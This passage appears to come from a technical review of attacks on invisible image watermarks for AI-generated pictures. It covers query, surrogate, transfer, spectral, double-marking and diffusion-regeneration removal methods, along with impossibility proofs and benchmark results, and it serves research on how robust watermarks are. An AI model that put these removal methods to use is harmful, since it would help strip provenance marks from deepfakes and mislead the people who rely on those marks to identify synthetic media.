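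An attacker must repeat these queries for every image. A limit on queries would hinder someone who wants to remove watermarks from thousands of images but would hardly matter to someone with one important image. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a fake image of Elon Musk dating Mary Barra, the head of General Motors.

The query attack also removed Stable Diffusion's default watermark, a hand-designed 136-bit mark. This proves little about the attack, because JPEG compression at fairly high quality was already enough to reduce the decoder's accuracy to chance.

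### With the method but not the key

*Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a secret key protects a watermark when the attacker knows the method. The attacker runs the published method on a public image generator with their own key, which gives them a surrogate detector whose gradient they can follow. If some steps of the method have no useful gradient, the attacker instead trains a neural network to read the watermark's messages. In the tests, the company watermarking its images used Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the attacker had only the weaker version 1.1.

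They tried two attacks using the surrogate. One adds a perturbation within an L∞ budget. The other, which closely resembles regeneration, passes the image through a pair of networks that compress and rebuild it. The attacker retrains these networks beforehand so that the rebuilt image looks the same but the surrogate misreads its message.

For each scheme, the table shows the attack that damaged the images least while leaving fewer than 10% of the marks detectable. The detection rates come from 1,000 images at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over three secret keys. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, and is 0 for identical images.

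| Scheme | Attack | Marks still detected | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Perturbation of up to 2 levels | 5.2% | 0.032 |
| WDM | Retrained compression | 2.0% | 0.056 |
| DWT | Retrained compression | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Retrained compression | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Retrained compression | 6.3% | 0.073 |

Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others. DWT and DWT-SVD are hand-designed marks from before neural watermarking, and compression removed DWT even without retraining. WDM normally puts its mark into the generator's training images, but retraining a generator would have taken too much computation, so Lukas and colleagues marked finished images instead. RivaGAN is a neural post-hoc scheme from 2019. Tree-Ring, from 2023, is a generation-time scheme that hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the generator's random starting numbers. Its detector runs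 the generator in reverse to look for the rings.

A single surrogate key was enough to defeat every scheme, and preparing the attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Lukas and colleagues call this success across keys a design flaw. If the key determined how a scheme hides its message, an attack tuned to one key should fail against another. There is some evidence that more varied keys would help. Perturbations of up to 10 levels failed to remove WDM or RivaGAN, and Lukas and colleagues suspect this is because the keys of these two schemes vary more.

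### With a collection of marked images

An attacker who does not know the watermarking method may still have many images marked with it. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary image classifiers to tell marked images from unmarked ones, then computed perturbations against these surrogates. They targeted Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, a post-hoc scheme designed to survive printing and photographing. For each scheme, the perturbations had roughly the same pattern across images, much like a universal perturbation, so the researchers could start each search from the previous image's result.

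Such an attack's success depends heavily on the surrogate's training images, as An, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *WAVES*, a benchmark of 26 attacks. They tested Tree-Ring, StegaStamp and Stable Signature, which retrains the last stage of an image generator so that all its images carry the mark. The table gives the share of marks still detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over three image collections and all attack strengths tested.

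| Surrogate's training images | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked images from the same generator | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Marked images and ordinary photographs | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Marked images with two users' payloads | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

The first case is unrealistic if a company marks everything its generator produces, because outsiders then have no unmarked images to train on. In the second case, the surrogate probably learned to tell photographs from generated pictures, which has nothing to do with the mark. The third case is the most worrying for Tree-Ring, since the attacker needs only marked images from two accounts. The two successful attacks damaged the pictures only slightly, averaging about 0.14 on An and colleagues' scale, where 0.1 marks the mildest tenth of all the attacked images in the benchmark and 0.9 the worst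 tenth.

Tree-Ring's detector first converts the picture into the generator's compressed internal form. The perturbations made with surrogates scrambled that whole form, so even with Tree-Ring they did not single out the mark itself. The same surrogates were no use for forgery, which requires adding a precise pattern. An and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the same compression network as the generator needs no surrogate detector. A perturbation of a few levels that disrupted the network's output brought Tree-Ring's detection rate close to zero. Many companies use public compression networks, and the benchmark cites OpenAI's DALL·E 3 as an example.

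Stable Signature and StegaStamp resisted attacks even when the surrogate classified images very accurately. Quiring and Rieck's far less accurate surrogate had succeeded against Broken Arrows, so a surrogate's accuracy does not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. For an attack to transfer, the surrogate has to rely on the same features as the real detector, but an ordinary classifier can use many other features to separate marked from unmarked images.

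### With dozens of surrogates

A surrogate watermarking system, with its own encoder and decoder, should have more in common with the target than an ordinary classifier does. Jiang and colleagues had tried one with limited success, because two decoders trained separately read different strings from the same image. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, used up to 100 of them. Their attacker has no access to the detector, the payload, the network's design or the training images. If Sᵢ(x) is the string of bits that surrogate i reads from the marked image x, the attack solves:

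minimise over δ: the average over i of ℓ(Sᵢ(x + δ), 1 − Sᵢ(x))

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

Here 1 − Sᵢ(x) is Sᵢ(x) with every bit flipped, ℓ measures the distance between two strings, and r is the attack budget. The surrogates' strings are meaningless because the surrogates were trained without access to the target's payload. But a change that flips the bits of dozens of decoders probably disturbs features that such decoders, including the target, generally use. The attack stops before every bit is flipped, since a two-sided detector would flag a fully inverted payload. Computing a separate perturbation for each surrogate and averaging them did not work, because averaging destroyed the patterns that made each one effective.

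Hu and colleagues trained the surrogates on images from DALL·E 2 and tested the attack on 1,000 images from each of two other image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The table shows results for HiDDeN targets of different designs. The surrogates all used a simple network and 30 bits. The last column is the average L∞ norm of the perturbation, in levels out of 255.

| Target | Surrogates | Marks removed | Size of change |
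|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 30 bits | 40 | 100% | 23 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 40 | 85% | 20 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 60 | 100% | 36 |
| ResNet, 64 bits | 100 | 85% | 38 |

In most cases, earlier transfer attacks removed no marks from the ResNet targets. These perturbations, however, are large compared with the 2 to 8 levels in most of the other experiments. The L∞ norm may exaggerate the damage because it measures only the largest change. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, is 1 for identical images. The altered images averaged above 0.97 with a budget of about 25 levels and above 0.92 with about 64.

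Hu and colleagues also derived limits on how well the attack should work. For one bit of the payload, let β be the chance that the target decoder read it correctly before the attack and p the chance that the attack flips it. The chance that the bit is correct afterwards lies between β − p (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |p + β − 1|. If β is 0.99 and p is 0.5, this chance is between 49% and 51%, so about half the bits match the payload, as in an unmarked image. The results mostly fell within these limits. But p depends on how closely the surrogates' bits follow the target's, and the researchers measured this using the target decoder, so an attacker without access to it could not predict the outcome.

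With 50 HiDDeN and 50 StegaStamp surrogates, the attack removed more than 77% of the marks from each of five schemes. All five are closely related to the surrogates, so this result does not show that the attack works against unfamiliar methods. The schemes are HiDDeN, StegaStamp, a version of each with a certificate, and Stable Signature, whose decoder comes from HiDDeN. The certificates did not help because they covered only smaller perturbations. The attack also worked against a hand-designed mark of the kind Stable Diffusion uses, though it needed more surrogates and the mark was weak. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the attack would work against an entirely new method.

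### An attack on the spectrum

Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, object that all these attacks assume too much, because outsiders rarely have a generator like the company's, unmarked images from it, the detector's outputs or the means to train 100 surrogates. Their own attack needs none of these and is based on an argument about where a robust watermark can be.

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradual ones to fine ripples, and together these make up its spectrum. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. A detector has to look for the mark in some property that every image has, and Kassis and Hengartner rule out the candidates in turn:

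1. Pixel values differ greatly between pictures. Forcing them into a common pattern would leave visible traces, unless the mark used only scattered pixels or the background, where cropping or noise could destroy it.
2. Changes to the waves in one region of the picture have the same problem.
3. Phases determine where things are in a picture, so they vary as much as the content does.
4. Amplitudes over the whole picture are much more alike, because nearly all photographs have strong broad waves and weak fine ones.

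"UnMarker: A Universal Attack on Defensive Image Watermarking" concludes that a robust watermark must lie in the amplitudes of the image's spatial frequencies. If the mark has to leave the content alone, it will mainly affect the high frequencies, where small changes go unnoticed. If it can alter the content a little, as StegaStamp and Tree-Ring do, it will mainly affect the low frequencies.

This argument by elimination is not a proof. The simple correlation detector is a counterexample to the first step, because its secret pattern lies in the pixel values and still survives heavy noise. But that mark would not survive a crop or shift that misaligned the pattern, so the argument is more persuasive for marks that must also withstand such edits.

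The attack changes the spectrum as much as it can without visibly changing the picture. If F is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into its waves, and d is a perceptual distance with a limit t, the attacker looks for a new image x′ that solves:

maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₁ subject to d(x, x′) ≤ t

The norm adds up the sizes of the differences at every frequency. Because the Fourier transform is linear, F(x′) − F(x) equals F(x′ − x), so this sum depends only on the change the attacker makes. For a change of a given L2 norm, the sum is largest when the change is spread evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have little strength at high frequencies, so an even change causes the largest relative disturbance there, where most invisible marks are supposed to be. But the change affects phases as well as amplitudes, so we can't conclude from the attack's success that the marks lie in the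 amplitudes alone.

Changing pixels one by one has little effect on the broad waves. Kassis and Hengartner therefore attack marks like StegaStamp's with filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours. They adjust the weights to disrupt the broad waves as much as possible within the perceptual limit. They also crop the image slightly.

Kassis and Hengartner tested the attack on seven published schemes. Even for the scheme that survived best, the detector found the mark in only 43% of the attacked images. They call the marks useless at this detection rate and conclude that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes. These schemes would indeed be useless to a company that needs to recognise nearly all its images. But a 43% chance of detection is still a considerable risk for the attacker. If the outcomes are independent, someone who posts five attacked images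 has only about a 6% chance that all five escape detection, and cannot check beforehand which ones will.

### Marking the image a second time

A watermark encoder makes a small change to an image that has a large effect on a detector, and a removal attack has to do the same. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) therefore attacked marked images simply by adding a second watermark. They used six post-hoc schemes to attack eight schemes on two image collections, or 96 combinations.

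The second mark that did the most damage to a post-hoc mark was usually one from the same method with a new random payload. StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal overwrote their own earlier marks almost completely, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest regeneration attacks in the comparison. The two generation-time marks, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, survived most second marks but did not survive ZoDiac's. ZoDiac marks an image by rebuilding it with a diffusion model, so regeneration may have contributed more to its success than the second mark did.

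Bulychev and colleagues then automated the attack for someone who does not know which watermarking method was used. A classifier guesses the method, and the program adds the second watermark that worked best against it in their tests. The table gives the results on MS-COCO images at a false positive rate of 1%. Tree-Ring and ZoDiac do not encode a string of bits.

| Scheme | Marks still detected | Bits read correctly |
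|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 53.5% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| Tree-Ring | 28.0% | – |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% | – |
| WAM | 86.2% | 70.7% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 74.9% |

RoSteALS and WAM watermarks resisted removal, so the owner could still tell that an image was marked. But the owner could not recover the message, because error correction in schemes like these typically needs about 90% of the bits to be right. WAM did not resist every attack in the comparison, and one regeneration attack left only 1.4% of its marks detectable.

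For most schemes, the second mark's payload can be read with about 99% of its bits correct. The attacker embeds their own payload instead of imitating the owner's, so this is not forgery. But it lets the attacker claim the picture as their own, with a mark that is easier to read than the original one.

These results cover recent schemes too, including Pixel Seal from 2025. However, they depend on access to the victim's encoder, which the attacker uses when a method overwrites its own mark. The encoder is available for all six post-hoc schemes, and Bulychev and colleagues did not test the attack on a system with a private encoder.

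### How much secrecy helps

The "Erasing the Invisible" contest, held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two tracks of 300 marked images each. Entrants knew the watermarking methods in one track but not in the other. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), written by the team that won both tracks, gives the leaderboards. In the table, detection is the share of marks still found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, damage combines eight measures of image quality, and the total is √(detection² + damage²). Lower is better throughout.

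| Track | Team | Detection | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method known | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Method known | Sony | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Method known | Sharif | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| Method unknown | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Method unknown | Sharif | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Method unknown | UFL | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

The contest leaderboards hardly support the claim that attackers remove more marks when they know the method, though Bulychev and colleagues cite the contest as evidence for it. The winners' detection scores correspond to 11 surviving marks when they knew the methods and 13 when they did not, but they damaged the images less when they did not. The Sharif team left twice as many marks detectable when it knew the methods as when it did not. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the two tracks used different images and may have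 used marks of different strength. Entrants could also submit results up to five times a day and see their scores, so even those who did not know the methods got some feedback from the detectors.

The winners also worked out part of what the organisers had withheld. They examined the 300 images by eye and sorted them into four groups. One group had faint traces near the borders, two had circles or squares in their spectra, and one had no visible traces. They then regenerated each group with settings chosen for it.

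In the other track, half the images carried a modified StegaStamp mark and half a variant of Tree-Ring. For StegaStamp, the winners used a public copy of the scheme to make 1,000 pairs of images with opposite payloads, then trained a network to turn one image of a pair into the other. The contest's detector was one-sided, so an inverted payload counted as removal, although a two-sided detector might have caught it. A sideways shift of a few pixels defeated Tree-Ring. Such a shift changes the phases of a picture's waves but barely changes their amplitudes, so either Tree-Ring's mark depends on phase, contrary to Kassis and Hengartner's argument, or it is not robust in their sense.

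Software can also do this kind of sorting. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to label each image with one of the eight schemes or as unmarked, using only a few hundred images of each kind. It was right 95.3% of the time on new images from the same collection and 87.8% of the time on images from a different one. Its most common mistake on the second collection was labeling unmarked images as marked, which would only lead an attacker to edit an image needlessly. A company that uses a published scheme therefore gains little by keeping its choice secret.

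An unpublished method is better protected because the classifier can identify only schemes it saw in training, and attackers can't train surrogates of the same design or run the encoder a second time. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies develop fundamentally different methods and keep them confidential. Lukas and colleagues agree that secrecy stops attacks tailored to the method, but only until someone learns how it works. Secrecy also gives no protection against attacks like UnMarker, which don't require knowledge of the method.

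Keeping the detector private has clearer benefits. An attacker who has its weights can remove nearly every mark with invisible changes, and one who can only query it freely can do so with fairly small changes after a few dozen attempts per image. Without either, the attacker has to accept larger changes, train many surrogates or rely on weaknesses in a particular scheme, and cannot check whether the mark is gone. But secrecy also keeps independent researchers from testing the mark, so a company that keeps both its method and its detector private has to judge the mark's strength from its own tests alone.

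## Removal by regenerating the image, and the proofs that removal is possible

An attacker usually optimizes an adversarial perturbation against the detector, its outputs, or a surrogate model, but regeneration requires none of these. Instead, the attacker damages the marked image, usually with random noise, and uses a generative model to rebuild a clean image from what is left. The attacker does not have to know who marked the image, or how.

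Adding noise alone is a poor way to remove a watermark. With the correlation detector described earlier, enough noise to hide the mark would destroy the picture. Generative models change this because they can repair pictures badly damaged by noise.

### Noise followed by reconstruction

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, a NeurIPS paper from 2024, write the attack as a single formula:

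x̂ = A( φ(f(x)) + z )

Here f(x) is the marked image and x̂ is the regenerated image. The embedding φ converts the marked image into another list of numbers, z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of those numbers, and A turns the noisy numbers back into an image.

In the simplest version, φ leaves the pixels unchanged and A is an ordinary noise filter. A compression network can serve as both φ and A, since it encodes the image in fewer numbers, adds some noise of its own and rebuilds the image. A diffusion model suits the task especially well because it is trained to remove noise from images. For regeneration, it starts from a noisy version of the marked image instead of pure noise, so it keeps the composition but redraws the fine detail.

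Other researchers had already proposed this procedure, called diffusion purification, as a defence that removes adversarial perturbations from an image before a classifier labels it. Like these perturbations, an invisible watermark is a faint pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain, so the procedure tends to remove it too.

The attacker has to choose the noise level σ. A good model returns the image with its mark intact if no noise is added, but unlimited noise destroys the picture along with the mark.

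### A bound on every detector

Zhao and colleagues prove that enough noise defeats any detector. Let Δ be the L2 distance between the original image x and its marked copy f(x), and suppose that the embedding multiplies this distance by at most L. The embeddings of x and f(x) are then at most LΔ apart.

As in the proof behind randomized smoothing, the noisy versions of x and f(x) differ only along the line that joins them, and the best possible test is a cut-off along that line. Measured in units of σ, the noisy originals centre on 0 and the noisy marked copies centre on a point at most LΔ/σ away. To keep the false positive rate at ε₁, the detector needs a cut-off of Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁), and it misses every marked copy that falls below it:

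share of marks missed ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ )

Rebuilding the picture cannot help the detector, because A works only from the noisy numbers and no processing can restore a difference that the noise has hidden. The bound applies even if the detector has the secret key, the original image and unlimited computing power. (Some lines of the printed proof divide by σ² instead of σ. The theorem itself has the correct form, since rescaling the noise to a standard deviation of 1 divides every distance by σ.)

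Suppose the ratio LΔ/σ is 1 and the false positive rate is 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the detector misses at least Φ(1.33), or 91%, of the marks. With a ratio of 3, it misses at least Φ(−0.67), or 25%. The stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, which Gowal and colleagues use for SynthID, helps the attacker.

| Ratio LΔ/σ | Least share missed, 1% false positives | Least share missed, 0.1% false positives | Least sum of the two error rates |
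|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 98% | 62% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 32% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The last column is the trade-off that Saberi and colleagues proved at about the same time in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*:

share of marks missed + share of false alarms ≥ 1 − erf( r / (2√2) )

where erf is the Gauss error function and r is again a distance divided by the noise. A company can move the threshold to exchange one kind of error for the other, but it cannot get the sum below this limit. A detector that guesses has a sum of 100%. The two theorems use the same calculation but define the distance differently. Zhao and colleagues use the size of the mark on one image, while Saberi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance between all marked and all unmarked images, which is the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other.

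Randomized smoothing protects a classifier because noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart. The same noise defeats a watermark detector, which has to tell a watermarked image from the nearby original.

The false positives in these theorems are unmarked images that have also been regenerated. A company could avoid the bound by flagging every image with traces of regeneration, but it would then be detecting the attack instead of the watermark, and would also flag photographs that people had innocently cleaned up with similar tools.

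Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how often regeneration fails to preserve image quality. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time to restore a noisy version of the unmarked original to within a chosen distance of that original. If the ratio is 1, the model fails on the marked copy at most about 9% of the time. If the ratio is 3, the limit is about 75%, which is too high to guarantee much. The theorem also assumes that the model can handle the noise. This usually can't be guaranteed for a neural network, so researchers have to test it image by image.

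### How much noise the bound requires

The correlation detector's mark changed each of 786,432 values by one level, so Δ is √786,432, or 887 levels. With noise of 10 levels, the ratio of Δ to the noise is 89, which is too high for the bound to guarantee anything. Lowering the ratio to 1 would take noise of 887 levels per value, but values only go up to 255. A mark with a PSNR of 40 decibels, typical of the schemes in these tests, is about two and a half times as large and would need noise of about 2,260 levels. If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, the bound therefore guarantees nothing unless there is enough noise to ruin the picture.

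A good embedding can improve the ratio by shrinking the mark more than the picture. Suppose φ keeps one direction in every 48 and the mark is spread evenly over all the directions. The mark then shrinks by a factor of √48, or about 7, while a photograph loses little because its strength lies mostly in a few broad patterns. Some embeddings remove a mark entirely. For example, if a scheme hides its message in the lowest-order bit of each pixel, an embedding that discards those bits has L = 0.

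For a neural embedding, nobody knows L in advance. Zhao and colleagues found that their network shrank the marks of all four schemes they tested, but they note that L could be much greater than 1, because neural networks have adversarial perturbations. If a designer made the mark an adversarial perturbation against the attacker's embedding, a tiny change to the pixels would cause a large change in the embedding's output, and the mark would resist regeneration through that network. The mark would have no extra protection against an attacker who used a different embedding or none.

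StegaStamp may already benefit from something like this. Saberi and colleagues measured the size of its marks as 17 in pixel space and 118 after embedding, almost seven times as large, whereas the marks of four fainter schemes changed by a factor between 1 and 2. Embedding units are arbitrary, so the comparison between schemes is more meaningful than the factors themselves.

To check their bound, Zhao and colleagues plotted it for a hand-designed scheme with L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, which implies that any detector misses at least 93% of the marks at a false positive rate of 1%. The scheme's own detector missed even more. But the 93% figure holds only for the network they used to embed the images, because they must have measured Δ after that step. If they had measured it in pixels, the noise for a 512 by 512 picture would be about 11 on a scale from 0 to 1, some twenty times more than they ever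 added.

Saberi and colleagues added noise directly to the pixels, and their bound explains very little of what they observed. At their middle level of noise, r is about 6 for RivaGAN's marks (assuming the usual 1,000 diffusion steps), so the theorem guarantees only that the two error rates add up to at least 0.2%, yet in the experiment RivaGAN's detector did little better than guessing. The guarantee may actually be somewhat higher, because Saberi and colleagues used the average size of the marks in place of the Wasserstein distance, which can be smaller than that average.

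The gap between proof and experiment has two plausible causes. First, the bound allows for a perfect detector that has the original image, while a real detector has only the image it is testing. Second, the bound counts only the damage from the noise, but the model does further damage when it redraws the image to resemble ordinary photographs, without the mark. So the experiments show that regeneration defeats existing detectors, but at realistic noise levels the proofs do not rule out a better detector that could find some of these marks.

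### What happened in the tests

Zhao and colleagues attacked four post-hoc schemes on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Two compression networks and a diffusion model each removed more than 99% of the marks from three of the schemes, including RivaGAN, at some strength. They removed 98% of RivaGAN's marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels. JPEG compression, blur, noise and changes in brightness or contrast all damaged the images more for the same rate of removal.

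A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels. RivaGAN's mark changes the picture by about 2.4 levels, so regeneration altered these images roughly three times as much as the mark did. An attacker who has the detector can remove a neural mark with a much smaller change, an adversarial perturbation of a quarter of a level.

StegaStamp was the exception. Only the diffusion model removed its marks effectively, and only with a lot of noise. This fits the theory, since StegaStamp's marks visibly blur the image and give it a PSNR of about 28 decibels, compared with about 40 for the other watermarks.

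Saberi and colleagues found the same pattern with three levels of noise. They measured the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random marked image a higher score than a random unmarked one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For Tree-Ring, the size of the mark is the distance between images generated with and without the mark.

| Scheme | Size of mark (L2) | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
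|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.3 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Blurring, compressing or purifying the attacked images again before detection did not bring the marks back, although an AUROC near 0.5 does not mean that every mark is gone.

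It is debatable how well the pictures survived. For the post-hoc schemes, the average PSNR fell from about 30 decibels with weak noise to 26 with medium and 24 with strong, and Saberi and colleagues say that the strongest version may change images too much for some uses. *WaTeRFlow* (2025), which tested regeneration on frames of generated video, reports that heavy noise suppresses marks but severely degrades the picture. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) argues that strong diffusion should not count as removal, because the model also changes details unrelated to the mark.

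That standard suits someone who needs a faithful copy of a particular image, such as a stolen photograph, but a believable fake does not have to meet it. PSNR can also be too lenient. Zhao and colleagues found that compression networks scored better on it than the diffusion model, although the networks' pictures looked blurrier.

People can also regenerate an image without meaning to remove its watermark. According to *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), several recent studies found that editing an image with a diffusion model can make its watermark much harder to detect. A company that trains its detector only on crops, filters and compression may therefore miss watermarks in images that ordinary users have edited with AI software. Conventional editing is less of a threat, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes current watermarks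 as persistent in standard editorial work.

### Marks that change the picture more

Both theorems require the mark to be small. With Tree-Ring, the same prompt produces visibly different pictures with and without the mark, and the difference is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. When Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration, Tree-Ring's detector still found at least 99.4% of the marks. They call such marks semantic, because the two pictures share their content but not their pixels, and suggest them as an alternative. They describe the visible difference as a trade-off for this robustness, but a user who only receives the marked picture may not mind it.

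Saberi and colleagues then attacked Tree-Ring and StegaStamp with the surrogate classifiers described in the previous section, each trained on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. For Tree-Ring, a budget of 2 levels out of 255 lowered the AUROC to 0.14, so the detector usually scored unmarked images higher than marked ones. Lowering StegaStamp's AUROC to 0.49 took a budget of 12 levels, which can leave visible traces. These figures overstate removal somewhat, because the attack also altered unmarked images to make them look marked.

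They report that the surrogate for Tree-Ring worked equally well whether its unmarked training images were generated or ordinary photographs. An and colleagues later found that training with photographs did not work at all. The attack may depend on training details that neither group isolated.

Another test shows how regeneration differs from an adversarial perturbation. Saberi and colleagues attacked Tree-Ring's images with a budget of 4 levels, which lowered the AUROC to 0.04. When they purified the attacked images with a diffusion model before running the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.89. Purification removed most of the perturbation's effect but not the mark, which lies in the composition of the picture. With a budget of 8 levels, the AUROC recovered only to 0.53, so an attacker who accepts slightly more damage to the image can overcome this defence.

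They also forged marks by using the encoder to watermark an image of pure noise, then blending that noise faintly into real photographs. This directly raises the false alarm rate, whereas regeneration forces a company to choose between false alarms and missed marks.

The paper concludes that a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". Soheil Feizi, one of its authors, was more pessimistic in Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* He said that faint marks "will never be able to become a reliable approach" and that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information". The theorem does not support these claims. With a ratio of 3, a detector can still in principle find up to three-quarters of the marks at a 1% false positive rate, which is a great deal of information. Most people who share a marked image also never try to remove the mark.

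### A random walk through good pictures

The noise bounds fail for marks that change the content, so a proof that covers those marks needs a different approach. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a strong watermark as one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible for text, images or any other output. The proof holds even if the company has a secret key, access to the inside of its own generator and a detector that also receives the original prompt.

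They measure quality by how well an output answers the prompt, not by how closely it matches the marked output. A student who asks for an essay can use any essay that would earn the same grade, and an attacker who asked for a picture of a beach may accept a different beach.

The attacker needs two tools, which the proof treats as oracles, meaning that it assumes they work and does not ask how. The quality oracle Q gives any output a score between 0 and 1. The perturbation oracle P makes a random change to an output, and with probability at least ε_pert the result is no worse than before. For a picture, P might repaint a small square. The attack repeats these steps:

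1. Apply P to the current output.
2. If Q gives the result at least the quality of the original marked output, keep it.
3. Otherwise discard it and try P again.

This is a random walk through the set of good outputs. If the walk can get from any good output to any other, and does not move in a fixed cycle, its position eventually depends hardly at all on where it began. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time. P and Q contain no information about the company's key, so the final output is almost independent of the key too. A detector with a false positive rate of ε_pos flags any such output with a probability of at most about ε_pos. The theorem follows:

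chance of success ≈ (1 − ε_pos) / 2

calls to P: at most proportional to the mixing time / ε_pert

If the false positive rate is 10% and half of all changes preserve quality, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. This is half of 90% because Zhang and colleagues assume good mixing only when the marked output is of at least median quality. If the walk also mixes well from worse starting points, the chance of success approaches 1 − ε_pos, the highest possible for an attacker without the key.

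The argument doesn't require an unmarked original or a limit on the size of the mark, so it also applies to marks added during generation. But it gives no figure for the mixing time, which can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − g), where g is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the walk takes longer to become independent of its starting point. If g is 0.9, this factor is 10. If the good outputs form two groups with few paths between them, g is close to 1 and the attack could take too long to be practical.

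Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on pictures with either Stable Signature's mark or Stable Diffusion's older hand-designed mark. They used an openly available generator to repaint small random squares, and discarded changes that made the picture worse according to a model trained on human preferences. After 100 accepted changes, the average p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked image would match the mark at least as well, rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for the hand-designed mark. GPT-4's comparisons of the pictures before and after, on a scale from −1 to 1, favoured the originals only slightly, with average scores of −0.09 and −0.14. Shapes and backgrounds had changed, but the pictures still fitted their prompts.

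Removing the hand-designed mark proves little, since ordinary compression already removes it. Zhang and colleagues also call the results preliminary because the generator that did the repainting was not much weaker than the ones whose marks it removed. Someone with an unmarked generator of equal quality has no need to remove marks and can make a new picture instead. Their text experiments are stronger evidence because they used a much weaker model to remove three kinds of mark from a language model's writing. GPT-4 judged the weaker model's own texts far worse in all 40 comparisons.

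### Whether the two oracles exist

Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle by arguing that judging an output is no harder than producing it, so a model good enough to write an essay can also grade one. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this for text by comparing various models' judgements of 795 altered texts with human judgements. The best model reached an F1 score of 77% (F1 combines two kinds of error, and 100% is perfect). A long walk uses the oracle at every step, so the oracle's mistakes accumulate.

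This objection is weaker for pictures, because an attacker can check each change by eye and reject the bad ones, though this is practical only for a few images.

The assumption of a perturbation oracle is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can watermark its output only if the prompt has many good answers, because it must choose among them in a way that depends on the key. A prompt with a single correct answer therefore rules out both the attacker's walk and the watermark. This argument shows that a watermarked prompt has many good outputs, but not that small steps connect them. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a request for a story, which either *Star Wars* or *The Lord of the Rings* would satisfy. Changing one into the other sentence by sentence would produce incoherent mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict quality oracle would reject.

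Larger steps could cross such gaps. Regenerating the image with heavy noise is a very large step, since it can redraw the whole picture at once. But larger steps are also more likely to spoil the picture or change what it shows.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the attack on three text watermarks, with seven ways of altering the text. To test mixing, they started from one of two texts and asked language models which one an altered version came from. The models identified the right text in all 4,555 tests, even after hundreds of changes, so the altered text still depended on the starting point. On average, the attack removed 26% of the marks, and only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts that had become worse. Results varied a lot. Changing one sentence at a time removed an estimated 49% of one scheme's marks without loss of quality, while changing single words removed none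 of another's.

These results do not contradict the theorem, which only describes what happens if its assumptions hold. They show that current tools fall well short of those assumptions for text. However, the attack can work without complete mixing. A quarter of the marks disappeared even though every text could still be traced to its origin, because the walk only has to remove the mark. Images may also be easier to attack than text, since repainting a patch of sky rarely makes the rest of the image incoherent.

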